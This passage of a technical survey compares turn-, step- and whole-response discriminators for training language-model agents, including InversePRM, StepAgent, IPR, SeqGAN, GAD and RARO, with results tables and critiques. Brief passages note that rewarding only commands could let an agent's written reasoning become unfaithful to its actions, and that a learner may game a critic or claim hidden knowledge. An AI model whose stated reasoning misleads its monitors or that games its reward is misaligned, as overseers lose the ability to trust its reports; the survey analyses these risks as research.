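InversePRM solved 31 more games than SFT, far more than chance would explain. Choudhury attributes this to learning to recover from mistakes, which the learner can practice only by acting in the game. Surprisingly, though, SFT on 10,000 demonstrations from an expert that succeeds 91% of the time produced a model no better than the starting one. A better-tuned SFT run might have narrowed the gap.

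The other differences are less certain. With 134 games, the sampling error on a success rate near 85% is about 3 points, so the second iteration's gain of five games could be luck. The largest remaining gap to the expert is on tasks with two objects, where InversePRM succeeded 64.7% of the time and the expert 94.1%. There were only 17 such games, and the first iteration hadn't improved on the starting learner's 35.3%.

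InversePRM learned faster than AgentPRM but ended up about level with it. It led by 12 games after one iteration and by one game after two, and a third iteration took AgentPRM to 88.1%. InversePRM also needed fewer attempts, but that comparison leaves out the work of producing its expert, which had learned by interacting with the game.

Two simple changes to AgentPRM closed most of the early gap. When Choudhury started half of the policy's training from states the expert had visited, the first iteration peaked at 82%. When he instead added a few lines to the training prompt telling the model to form a strategy and explore, the first iteration peaked at 84% without any expert data. The slow start of outcome training was therefore largely an exploration problem, and a discriminator is only one way to solve it.

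Choudhury also used the PRM to choose turns during play, sampling up to 32 candidates and taking the one with the highest Q. This raised the starting learner from 64.9% to 69.0% and the policy from the first iteration from 82.8% to 88.0%. The score evidently helps to rank individual turns, and it helps more once the policy proposes good ones.

Success rates from other papers make poor comparisons. GPT-4o scored 65.7% in ALFWorld with Choudhury's prompt, but *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) lists 48.0% for a prompted GPT-4o, even though it allows 50 turns instead of 30.

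### Support for turns, but no test against another unit

These results show that a turn-level discriminator can train an agent that acts in an environment without an outcome reward. Task success still played a small role, because the algorithm keeps the policy that does best on validation tasks. This evidence is more relevant to agents than the math experiments with AIRL-S, where an outcome reward made up half of the learner's objective.

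The comparison doesn't show that turns are a better unit than tokens or trajectories, because every other method in it differs from InversePRM in something besides the unit scored. SFT involves no practice in the environment. AgentPRM uses no demonstrations, and it also scores turns. A fair test would keep the expert, the learner's attempts and online DPO the same, and change only what the classifier scores.

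When the unit is a whole trajectory, there is no next turn, so Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) reduces to a single score and the classifier becomes an ordinary trajectory discriminator. Comparing turn-level with trajectory-level discrimination would therefore mix the effect of the unit with the effect of learning values. A third run, with a turn discriminator that outputs a plain one-step reward, could separate the two effects. Without that run, it is also unclear how much of InversePRM's success comes from the value difference.

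Scoring turns makes sense in a game like this because turn boundaries stay fixed however the learner formats its text, and because the trainer can sample several turns from the same history and compare them fairly. However, the experiment doesn't test these arguments.

### The command with or without its reasoning

A turn in ALFWorld consists of a reason, written as free text, and a command. In Choudhury and Sodhi's version of the game, the command comes from a list of allowed actions, so it has no style. A discriminator that takes only the command as input can't identify the learner by the wording of its reasons.

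Write z for the reasoning, c for the command and h for the history. The probability of the command alone is a sum over all the reasoning that could precede it:

$$\pi(c\mid h) = \sum_z \pi(z\mid h)\,\pi(c\mid h,z).$$

For expert and learner turns from the same history, a perfect command discriminator compares the expert's value of this sum with the learner's. Suppose both go to the countertop 60% of the time, the expert because mugs are usually near the coffee machine and the learner because the countertop comes first in the list. A discriminator with access to the reasons can easily separate the two, but one that scores only commands gives this choice log-odds of zero. It can penalize the learner's poor reason only in houses where that reason leads to a different command, such as one where the coffee machine is on a shelf.

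How much this loses depends on what the agent remembers. Choudhury and Sodhi's agents see their past observations and commands but not their earlier reasoning, so reasoning can affect the rest of the attempt only through the command it leads to. A learner that matches the expert's commands after every history will do everything the expert does in the house, whatever reasoning it writes first. If the agent keeps its reasoning in its history, as many do, a bad plan can influence commands many turns later, and a command discriminator detects the problem only when those commands appear.

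Even if the score ignores the reasoning, online DPO still makes all the tokens of the preferred turn more likely, so a good command reinforces whatever text came before it. The unit of discrimination would then be the command, while the unit of credit would be the whole turn. Over time the reasons could become wrong, or unrelated to the commands, without lowering the reward. This would matter if people relied on the reasons to understand or monitor the agent.

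Scoring the reasoning is risky when the expert has information that the learner lacks. Choudhury and Sodhi told GPT-4o where the objects were and had it correct the learner's reasons and commands. After one round of training, the learner succeeded 73.1% of the time when the corrections made little use of the hidden information, 91.0% when they made moderate use of it, and 5.2% when use was unrestricted and the corrected reasons stated hidden facts. Choudhury and Sodhi trained with SFT, but a discriminator trained on such data would also reward the learner for claiming to know where the mug is. Dropping the reasons would solve only part of the problem, because an expert that knows the mug's location also goes straight there.

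Commands can contain shortcuts too. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robot benchmark based on a game with a peg and a ball, the expert's actions stayed within about 0.2 meters per second, while the learner's ranged up to 1.0. A GAIL discriminator may have told them apart by speed alone. In a tool call, the shortcut could be the phrasing of a search query or a habit of filling in optional arguments. ALFWorld's fixed list of commands rules this out, but it could happen in a web shop where the agent writes its own search queries.

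### Recent work on tool calls

Researchers who train tool-calling agents often score the call and ignore the reasoning, usually by matching the call to a reference rather than using a discriminator. One baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025) splits Claude's traces into single turns and gives a reward of 1 only if the tool's name and all its arguments match Claude's exactly. Because the histories all come from the traces, the learner gets no practice in states reached through its own actions. *Tool-R0* (2026) also computes its accuracy reward from the tool calls alone, and lowers it for extra calls.

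*PACT* (2026) gives partial credit for the right tool or arguments and averages this credit over the calls in a turn. Each token's advantage then combines a score for its turn with one for the whole trajectory.

Matching takes little compute and ignores how the agent phrases its reasoning, but it penalizes valid alternatives. An agent that checks the shelf before the countertop may find the mug just as quickly, yet exact matching would give that turn no reward. *MENTOR* (2025) calls strict imitation of a sequence of calls too rigid and rewards alignment with the teacher's strategy without enforcing an order. A discriminator could in principle learn which alternatives the expert also uses, if the demonstrations include enough of them.

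Adversarial imitation of tool calls is still rare. StepAgent, which contrasts single actions on web tasks, comes closest to InversePRM. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Escaping the Verifier* apply a discriminator or critic to whole answers. *TAD* (2026) extends adversarial training to robots that follow language instructions and learns the reward from a teacher's recorded trajectories.

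*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from tool calls, but in a very simple setting. The task is arithmetic with five tools, in chains of one to five calls. Each of five demonstrators is competent with only one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others, so the learner has to combine their skills. The traces contain no reasoning, and a placeholder replaces each intermediate result, so the model can write the whole chain without waiting for any tool to reply. The setting therefore lacks the stylistic shortcuts and the unpredictable environment that make the choice of unit difficult for agents.

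## Contrasting single actions on web tasks: StepAgent and IPR

InversePRM takes its expert transitions from the expert's attempts and its learner transitions from the learner's, so the two classes seldom share a history. Two systems from 2024, StepAgent and Iterative Step-level Process Refinement (IPR), give both classes the same history. They put the learner at each point of an expert's recorded attempt, let it act, and contrast its action with the expert's. Both research groups tested their systems on WebShop, a simulated online store in which an agent searches and clicks until it buys something. WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request.

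### Practicing at every step of the expert's record

*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes StepAgent, which splits each expert trajectory into one exercise per action, so a five-turn shopping attempt becomes five exercises. In the third, the prompt contains the task, the expert's first two turns and the resulting page, and the learner writes turn three. The shop never executes that turn. The fourth exercise continues from the expert's third turn, whatever the learner wrote, so all the exercises can run in parallel without waiting for a website to respond.

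Each exercise gives two actions for the same history h, one by the expert (a_E) and one by the learner (a_L). The implicit-reward version of StepAgent feeds them straight into the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_E\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_E\mid h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_L\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_L\mid h)}\Big).$$

Here π_ref is a reference copy of the learner, and β controls how far the policy may move from it.

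This version has no separate discriminator, but the loss is still that of a classifier, one that guesses which of two actions is the expert's. Over many pairs, the loss is lowest when β log(π/π_ref) equals log(π_E/π_L) plus a constant for each history. This is the same log ratio that a perfect turn discriminator would give. If the reference is the learner that wrote the actions and β is 1, the solution is the expert's policy. A smaller β overshoots. If the expert picks a certain jacket 80% of the time and the learner 50%, the solution at β = 0.5 picks it 94% of the time. (Training normally stops well before that point.)

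The inverse-reinforcement version trains a GAIL-style discriminator on the two sets of actions, then runs PPO with log D as the reward. The printed discriminator loss samples both terms from the learner, which is presumably a mistake. The reward is never positive, but that can't encourage early stopping because each attempt is a single action. However, log D makes the differences in reward between good actions small. Raising D from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to log D, but 2.40 to the log-odds.

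Deng and colleagues argue that both versions make the learner's occupancy measure match the expert's. This is true if the learner acts exactly like the expert after every expert history, because it then never leaves those histories. If the match is imperfect, the exercises, like SFT data, contain no information about which states the learner reaches after a mistake.

### StepAgent's results and its reward ablation

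The tests covered seven sets of tasks. Besides WebShop, they included choosing the right element on real web pages (Mind2Web), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), ALFWorld, and three sets of questions that take several searches to answer. These are the scores with Llama 3 8B, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Mean |
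|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.6 | 54.5 | 67.8 | 50.3 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 30.6 | 49.5 |
| PPO on the final reward | 63.2 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 51.0 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 30.4 | 49.8 |
| DPO on trajectories | 64.0 | 56.9 | 70.3 | 52.6 | 35.1 | 48.5 | 31.6 | 51.3 |
| ETO | 65.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 54.0 | 35.2 | 49.4 | 32.3 | 53.2 |
| StepAgent, implicit | 67.2 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 55.8 | 38.1 | 51.3 | 34.4 | 55.1 |
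| StepAgent, inverse | 67.6 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 55.9 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 34.1 | 55.4 |

The DPO baseline uses the learner's trajectories as the losing examples. ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization) also applies DPO to whole trajectories, contrasting successful ones with failed ones.

Using an explicit discriminator made little difference to StepAgent's results. Across these seven sets and the same seven with Mistral 7B, the inverse version never led the implicit one by more than 0.7 points, and it trailed in five of the fourteen comparisons. ALFWorld has 134 test games, so the 0.6-point lead in the table amounts to less than one game.

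Comparing the DPO baseline with StepAgent's implicit version comes fairly close to testing the unit of discrimination. Both apply the same loss to expert and learner behavior, but the baseline contrasts whole trajectories and StepAgent contrasts turns. StepAgent scored 3.8 points higher on average with each model, and its lead was largest on ScienceWorld, which has the longest tasks at about 14 turns. But StepAgent also gets a comparison from every turn instead of one per trajectory, and it always practices on the expert's histories. Either difference could explain the gain. StepAgent's average lead over ETO is smaller, about two points, and doesn't grow with task length.

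Deng and colleagues then varied the reward for the inverse version. Their table marks the three rows as follows:

| Reward | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | HotpotQA | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 65.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 53.2 |
| Step reward only | 67.6 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 37.8 | 55.4 |
| Both | 68.0 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 38.9 | 55.9 |

In the table, removing the step reward lowers the score by 2.3 points on both WebShop and ScienceWorld. The paper's discussion instead reports drops from 68.0 to 67.2 on WebShop and from 64.8 to 63.6 on ScienceWorld, but 67.2 and 63.6 are the scores of the implicit version, which has no final reward.

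A bigger problem is that the final-reward row matches ETO's scores on all seven sets of tasks, to the decimal. If the row is ETO, it differs from the other two in its training algorithm and data as well as its reward. PPO on the final reward is closer to StepAgent's inverse version and did much worse, at 63.2 on WebShop. So the ablation can't show how much of the gain over outcome training comes from scoring each step. The comparison between step reward alone and both rewards is more informative, and adding the final reward raised scores by only half a point on average.

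On WebShop, the implicit version's performance peaked after three training iterations and the inverse version's after seven, and both then declined. Deng and colleagues suggest that the learner's actions had become too similar to the expert's to give a clear contrast. That fits the theory, since a discriminator with an output near D = 0.5 can barely tell the two apart and has little but noise left to learn from.

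### IPR: judging an action by what follows

In StepAgent, the label on an action records only who took it. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, also measure how well the action turns out:

1. They train a model with SFT on the expert's trajectories and freeze a copy of it as the scorer.
2. At each turn of an expert trajectory, the learner takes its own action and carries on to the end of the task.
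3. To value an action, the scorer finishes the task from that point five times. The average final reward is the action's value. (A final action simply gets the reward it earned.)
4. If the learner's action is worth less than the expert's by more than a set threshold, and the learner's attempt also ends with a lower reward, IPR treats the action as a mistake and forms a contrasting pair.

Suppose the expert picks size M and the scorer's five completions from there average 0.90. The learner picks L, and the completions from there average 0.62. The gap of 0.28 is far above WebShop's threshold of 0.01, so the learner's choice counts as a mistake if the learner's purchase also scored lower than the expert's.

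From that turn on, everything the expert did becomes the winning side of the pair, and everything the learner did becomes the losing side. If the learner picks L and then checks out correctly, the loss makes the checkout less likely too. The value estimate determines where the contrast begins, but the unit of credit is the rest of the attempt, so a mistake in the first turn produces a pair of whole trajectories.

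IPR sums three losses with equal weight: DPO on these step pairs, DPO on pairs of whole trajectories with higher and lower rewards, and SFT on the winning trajectories. It includes the SFT loss because DPO depends only on the difference between the two sides of a pair. The DPO loss can therefore fall even while the expert's actions become less likely, as long as the learner's actions become less likely faster.

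### How much each loss contributes

These are average rewards for Llama 2 7B, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the SQL tasks, the agent queries a database to answer a question. The two ALFWorld columns are for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of games.

| Training | WebShop | SQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| PPO on the final reward | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
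| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| PPO on step values | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

PPO on step values did worse than ETO on every task except SQL. A score for each step is evidently not enough if the policy update is unstable.

Xiong and colleagues report the best of several iterations for both IPR and ETO, which affects the comparison on WebShop. IPR scored 71.3 after its fourth iteration, but its scores after the third (68.2) and fifth (68.1) were less than a point above ETO's best. IPR also beat ETO on WebShop and SQL with three other base models, so its lead doesn't come only from choosing a good iteration. But the lead may not carry over to other setups. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran both methods as baselines in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* and got nearly equal average scores.

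Gao and colleagues argue that values for single steps are too noisy with only a few rollouts each. They keep IPR's step pairs and add pairs of action groups. One group might be going to the fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. If a ten-turn attempt splits into three groups, 30 rollouts give ten per group instead of three per turn, which cuts the standard error by a factor of 1.8. However, a group's value doesn't show which of its actions was the mistake.

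Xiong and colleagues removed one loss at a time:

| Losses | WebShop | SQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without step pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without SFT | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Removing the step pairs lowered scores by 3.3 to 4.9 points, about twice as much on average as removing the trajectory pairs. This supports contrasting from the point of the mistake, though step pairs are also more numerous, which may explain part of the difference. Removing the SFT loss hurt most. Training on the contrasts alone left the SQL agent 23 points below the SFT model it had started from.

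The rollouts take time. Three iterations of IPR on WebShop took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 for ETO and one for SFT. Xiong and colleagues also trained a reward model on 70,000 actions labeled with values to replace the rollouts. With this reward model, Llama 3 8B scored 70.6, compared with 66.2 without step rewards and 72.0 with rollouts, even though none of the labeled actions came from Llama 3 8B.

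### The same history, or a pool of different ones

The difference from InversePRM appears in the turns after a mistake. With pooled transitions, a wrong size in turn three keeps the log-odds at −2.08 for the next two turns, as in the earlier shopping example. In StepAgent, the exercise for turn four starts from the expert's history, with the right size selected, and adding the jacket to the basket scores zero. The style of the history can't identify the learner, because the expert wrote it in both cases, so only the new turn can contain source shortcuts. They are still possible there because the agents write a rationale before each action, and in the question-answering tasks the expert was GPT-4.

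The comparison loses coverage because it uses only the expert's histories. Suppose the learner has a 10% chance at each turn of doing something the expert never would. By the last turn of a 14-turn task, about three-quarters of its attempts have left those histories, and StepAgent has not trained it on any of the situations that follow. Pooled transitions include those situations, as do expert queries of the kind Ke and colleagues propose.

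IPR only partly covers states that the expert never reached. The learner enters these states after a wrong action, but they appear only on the losing side of a step pair. If the learner recovers and earns as much reward as the expert did, IPR forms no pair, so the recovery gets no credit.

Published ALFWorld scores don't show which approach is better, because the methods used different models and different amounts of training data. InversePRM's learner reached 86.6% after training on 10,000 demonstrations, while StepAgent used 3,321 and IPR used 2,851.

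Two branches with the same text history may also start from different environment states. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, a comparison measures the effect of an action only if both branches restart from the same complete state, including anything the text leaves out, and continue under the same policy, reward and rules for chance events. If something relevant is hidden, the same records can be consistent with an action that helps and with one that does equal harm. In WebShop, every click has a fixed result, so replaying the expert's clicks restores the state. In a live shop, the last medium-sized item could sell out between two rollouts. StepAgent doesn't execute the learner's actions, so its score measures only how typical an action is of the expert.

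### When another action would do as well

Suppose the expert searches for "waterproof jacket medium" and the learner searches for "men's rain jacket." StepAgent treats the learner's search as the worse action in the pair, even though both searches may lead to the same jacket.

If the expert's records contain both kinds of search in similar situations, the comparisons cancel out, because each kind is preferred about as often as it is rejected. This only happens if the model generalizes across histories, since each exact history usually comes with just one expert action. Adding the final reward helps somewhat, because a different search that leads to the right purchase still gets the full reward, but Deng and colleagues left it out of their standard method to avoid running the environment.

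IPR's threshold addresses this more directly, because an action that works as well as the expert's shouldn't produce a pair. But with five rollouts, chance differences are large. Suppose the expert's action and the learner's both lead to success 60% of the time. In ALFWorld, where the threshold is 0.5 and each attempt either succeeds or fails, the learner's action will appear worse by that margin about 5% of the time. At WebShop's threshold of 0.01, the figure would be 37% if rewards were all-or-nothing, and higher with WebShop's graded rewards because they leave fewer ties. IPR also requires the learner's attempt to end worse, which removes some of the actions wrongly marked as mistakes.

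Xiong and colleagues found that up to 82% of their WebShop pairs were in the right order according to a separate scoring rule for web pages. But they used a threshold of 0.35 for that check, and pairs with smaller gaps are probably less reliable.

An action's value also depends on the scorer. Sorting the results by price may be a good move for an agent that can use the sorted list, but a poor one for an SFT model that always clicks on the first result. If the learner's action scores higher than the expert's, IPR discards the step comparison instead of reversing it, so it doesn't penalize the better action in the step pairs but doesn't reward it there either.

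Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, try to learn from the alternatives without ranking them. At each expert state, the learner proposes several other actions, and the environment executes them. In one version, the learner trains to predict the resulting page or message before ordinary SFT on the expert's actions. The first stage doesn't penalize valid alternatives, but the second still trains the learner to copy only the expert. In the other version, the learner writes an explanation of why the expert's action was preferable and trains on both the explanation and the action. When two actions are equally good, the learner must make up a difference to explain. Both versions beat plain imitation across eight environments, including web navigation and tool use.

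### Rewarding resemblance to the expert's action

Later work often replaces the discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, also start the learner from each point in an expert's solution. It writes some private reasoning and then an action, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where M is the number of matching elements in the learner's and expert's actions and T is their combined length. An output in the wrong format gets −1. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the learner can think in its own way, and a near miss earns partial credit.

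However, actions with similar text can have very different consequences. If the elements are characters, clicking on L when the expert clicked on M scores 0.875, because seven of the eight characters in "click[L]" match. Searching for "medium waterproof jacket" when the expert searched for "waterproof jacket medium" scores only 0.78. GRPO compares actions only with others from the same history, so these two rewards are never compared. But the method drops groups whose rewards barely vary, and a group with three clicks on M and one on L has a standard deviation of only 0.05.

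In math, the researchers found that giving the learner the title of the expert's next step helped. The title narrows down the valid alternatives because it shows which route the expert took.

They also varied the unit, comparing similarity rewards for single steps with one similarity reward for a complete solution. The reported averages on math contests and problem sets are 27.6 for steps and 25.9 for complete solutions. But the seven individual scores for steps have a mean of only 26.9, which would cut the lead from 1.7 points to 1.0. Two extra problems solved on the AIME contests account for most of that smaller lead. SFT on the expert's final solutions scored 16.3, compared with 24.6 for the untrained model, so the choice between imitating tokens and rewarding similar actions mattered far more than the choice between steps and solutions.

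For software agents, an action is a command the agent sends to the code repository. Deng, Hsu and colleagues turned 5,000 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single-step exercises for a 7-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the trained model fixed 14.8% when told which files to edit and 8.6% when it had to find them. SWE-Gym-7B, a supervised fine-tuned model built on the same base, fixed 8.4% and 4.2% under the same two conditions. SWE-Gym-7B's demonstrations came from an earlier project, so the difference may be partly due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet being a better expert.

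*DeepTool* (2026) uses the same arrangement for reasoning with tools. It starts every training example from the expert's history, rewards agreement with the expert's tool call and does not constrain the reasoning. *DeepTool* claims that expert histories stop errors from propagating. This is true during this stage of training, but in use the agent still has to continue from its own mistakes.

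## Whole responses: from SeqGAN to RARO

StepAgent compares single actions. In the first adversarial text generators, and in several systems from the past year, the discriminator instead gives one score to a finished text. Early researchers worked mainly on dividing that score among the tokens, while recent ones mostly leave it undivided and work on the discriminator.

### SeqGAN and its successors

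When a generative adversarial network produces images, the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to make the picture look more real. This doesn't work for text, because words are discrete and can't be changed slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gets around this by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's probability D as its reward, as GAIL did for robot control in the same year.

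SeqGAN's discriminator scored only finished texts. To credit the earlier tokens, the trainer had the generator complete the text N times from each point and averaged the scores:

$$Q(y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}\big),$$

where every completed text Y⁽ⁿ⁾ begins with the first t tokens. The unit of discrimination was the whole text, but the unit of credit was the token. IPR values an agent's actions in much the same way, except that it averages task rewards instead of discriminator scores.

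Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew, using 10,000 texts of 20 tokens. They measured how improbable the generated texts were in that language, so lower scores are better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, ordinary likelihood training 9.04 and random tokens 10.31. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to pick out the human poems from a mix of 20 real poems, 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from likelihood training. The experts attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to humans, compared with 42% for likelihood training and 60% for the real poems.

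The completions are practical for 20-token texts but not for long ones. With five completions per token, crediting a 20-token text takes about 950 extra tokens, or 48 times its length. The 360-token shopping attempt would take about 323,000, or 900 times its length, and the actions in each completion would also have to be run in the shop. Updating the discriminator after every generator step kept training stable. When the generator trained for many steps between updates, it improved quickly at first, but then the outdated discriminator began to give it misleading feedback.

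*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) describes a much faster alternative to the completions. The discriminator was trained on unfinished replies as well as finished ones, so that it could score any prefix directly. This made it less accurate, which fits the earlier overlap calculation, since a short prefix contains little evidence about who wrote it. The paper also notes a weakness of adversarial rewards at any unit. The rewards encourage or discourage only the generator's own replies, so the generator is never directly exposed to the human reply.

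ScratchGAN, the model in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), used no likelihood training. An untrained generator writes gibberish, and a whole-text discriminator would reject all of it, leaving the generator nothing to learn from. ScratchGAN's discriminator therefore scored the prefix after every token. The reward rose linearly with the discriminator's output, D, which kept the reward bounded and so helped stabilize training. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) says that ScratchGAN still relied heavily on engineering, including large batches to reduce variance and regularization of the discriminator. It describes text GANs in general as frequently unstable and extremely sensitive to their settings and random starting weights.

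All these models were superseded long ago. A modern learner already writes fluently before adversarial training begins, so a discriminator that judges whole texts can't reject them all as gibberish. ScratchGAN's main reason for scoring every token therefore mostly no longer applies.

### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

The whole-response discriminator returned in November 2025. The researchers behind *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* wanted to train small models on the answers of GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model available only through its text output. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts the discriminator as a copy of the learner and reads one score, s(y), from the last token of a response. The discriminator trains on pairs of answers, the expert's y_E and the learner's y_L:

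$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_E)-s(y_L)\big).$$

Comparing two answers to the same prompt is easier than labeling answers one at a time. The optimal score s is the response's log ratio plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the discriminator doesn't have to score answers to different prompts on the same scale. The constant doesn't affect the learner, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o rated a 3-billion-parameter learner at 48.9 when trained with the pairwise loss, 47.9 with ordinary classification and 47.5 with SFT.

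GAD beat SFT for all five learners when GPT-5-Chat was the expert. The largest learner, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on held-out chat prompts, compared with 50.6 after SFT and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers. But the judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to reward detail, and the researchers picked each learner's best-rated checkpoint among those with acceptable lengths. The 14B learner's answers averaged 439 tokens, up from 322 before training, while the expert's averaged 329. A discriminator that closely matched the expert's distribution would have penalized this extra length, and some of GAD's lead may come from the judge rewarding it.

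GAD also depends on the learner and discriminator being closely matched. Both normally get one epoch of preliminary training. Skipping this for the learner lowered a 7B learner's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which the researchers attribute to the discriminator telling the answers apart too easily. Skipping it for the discriminator lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below SFT. Roughly doubling the discriminator's size didn't help.

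### RARO: a critic that reasons first

*Escaping the Verifier*, also from November 2025, replaces the scoring network with a language model that reasons before it decides. The method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), shows this critic a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the learner. The critic names the expert's answer or declares a tie. Both models train by reinforcement learning, with these rewards in the math experiments:

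| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Names the learner's answer | 0 | 1 |

The option to declare a tie matters most when the learner succeeds. If the learner's answer is identical to the expert's, a critic without this option can only guess, so the learner gets a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A critic with the option does better by declaring a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55%, so it declares one here and the learner reliably gets 0.6. In training on math problems, the critic's rate of declaring ties settled at about 70%.

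The learner reasons before it answers, but the critic is given only the answers, because many expert records contain no reasoning. The math problems came with worked solutions, which the researchers discarded. A token or step discriminator would therefore have no expert reasoning to compare with the learner's. SFT on such records can teach a model to state answers, but not how to work them out.

The researchers tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the learner writes an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 general math problems. In the third task, the learner writes a poem from a prompt, and GPT-5 compares it with a published poem. The table shows percent accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate for poems, with the learner's size in parentheses. The DPO results are from the best of three rounds.

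| Training | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (1.5B) | DeepMath (3B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poems (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO, expert against learner | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Answer checker | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – |

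On DeepMath, RARO achieved 55% to 60% of the improvement from an answer checker without using one. The DPO baseline also compares the expert's whole answers with the learner's, but the 7B model scored 20.6 points lower with DPO than with RARO. Since both methods use the same unit, the gap must come from something else, such as the practice in reasoning or the critic.

Removing one part of RARO at a time gave these results on DeepMath with the 1.5B learner:

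| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3 |
| Separate models as learner and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| One answer at a time instead of pairs | 36.9 |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9 |
| No earlier answers in the critic's training | 35.4 |

Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the first two drops could be chance. The last two versions did no better than SFT. Without reasoning, the critic labeled every pair a tie, which gave the learner no training signal. Without pairs, the reward fluctuated much more. Half of the critic's comparisons normally use answers from earlier in training. When the researchers left those out, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic again labeled every pair a tie. They suggest that the learner was cycling through tricks that the critic no longer detected.

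The poetry runs were less stable, even with every component included. Both models' rewards oscillated, though the quality of the poems rose overall. In this task the critic gets 0.5 for a tie, no more than it would average by guessing, so it has little incentive to declare a tie when it is unsure.

On Countdown, a RARO step took 15% longer than a step of training with a checker, and RARO needed more steps to reach similar accuracy. On DeepMath, a RARO step took 32% longer.

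### Why reasoning suits a coarse unit

A discriminator that scores 360 tokens in a single pass can rely on whatever feature separates most pairs, which was word choice in the earlier two-word example. A critic that reasons can instead work through the problem, find where two answers diverge and decide which is right. Seeing the whole response helps, because whether a step is correct often depends on what came before it. The critic can then base its verdict on a single error, even if the answers also have many small differences in style.

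The drop from 41.3% to 35.9% without critic reasoning supports this explanation. So does a tournament in which the trained critic chose among 16 answers from the same learner, which raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Because all the answers came from the learner, a critic that had learned only to recognize the expert's style would have had little basis for choosing between them. A simple majority vote might have achieved some of the gain, however.

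The discriminator in the Generative Adversarial Reasoner also wrote an analysis, but it did worse when slices were longer than about 800 tokens. Its analysis may have been too brief to check a long slice properly. No experiment has tested this by varying the length of the text and the length of the critic's reasoning together.

### Correct answers only

Where a checker exists, the discriminator can concentrate on what the checker misses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals in a method called VARL:

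$$R(y) = c(y)\,D\big(\phi(y)\big).$$

Here c(y) is 1 if the response passes the checker and 0 otherwise, and φ(y) is the part or description of the response that the discriminator receives. The discriminator is a language model with a classification output and no reasoning step. It trains on human demonstrations and the learner responses that pass the checker. Excluding failed responses keeps it from relying on obvious failures, so it has to find differences between correct responses.

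Using D instead of the log-odds matters because the reward is multiplied by the result of the check. A correct response with D = 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39, so with log-odds the learner would get a higher reward by failing the check and receiving zero. D is never negative, and its upper limit of 1 keeps the variance of the updates down.

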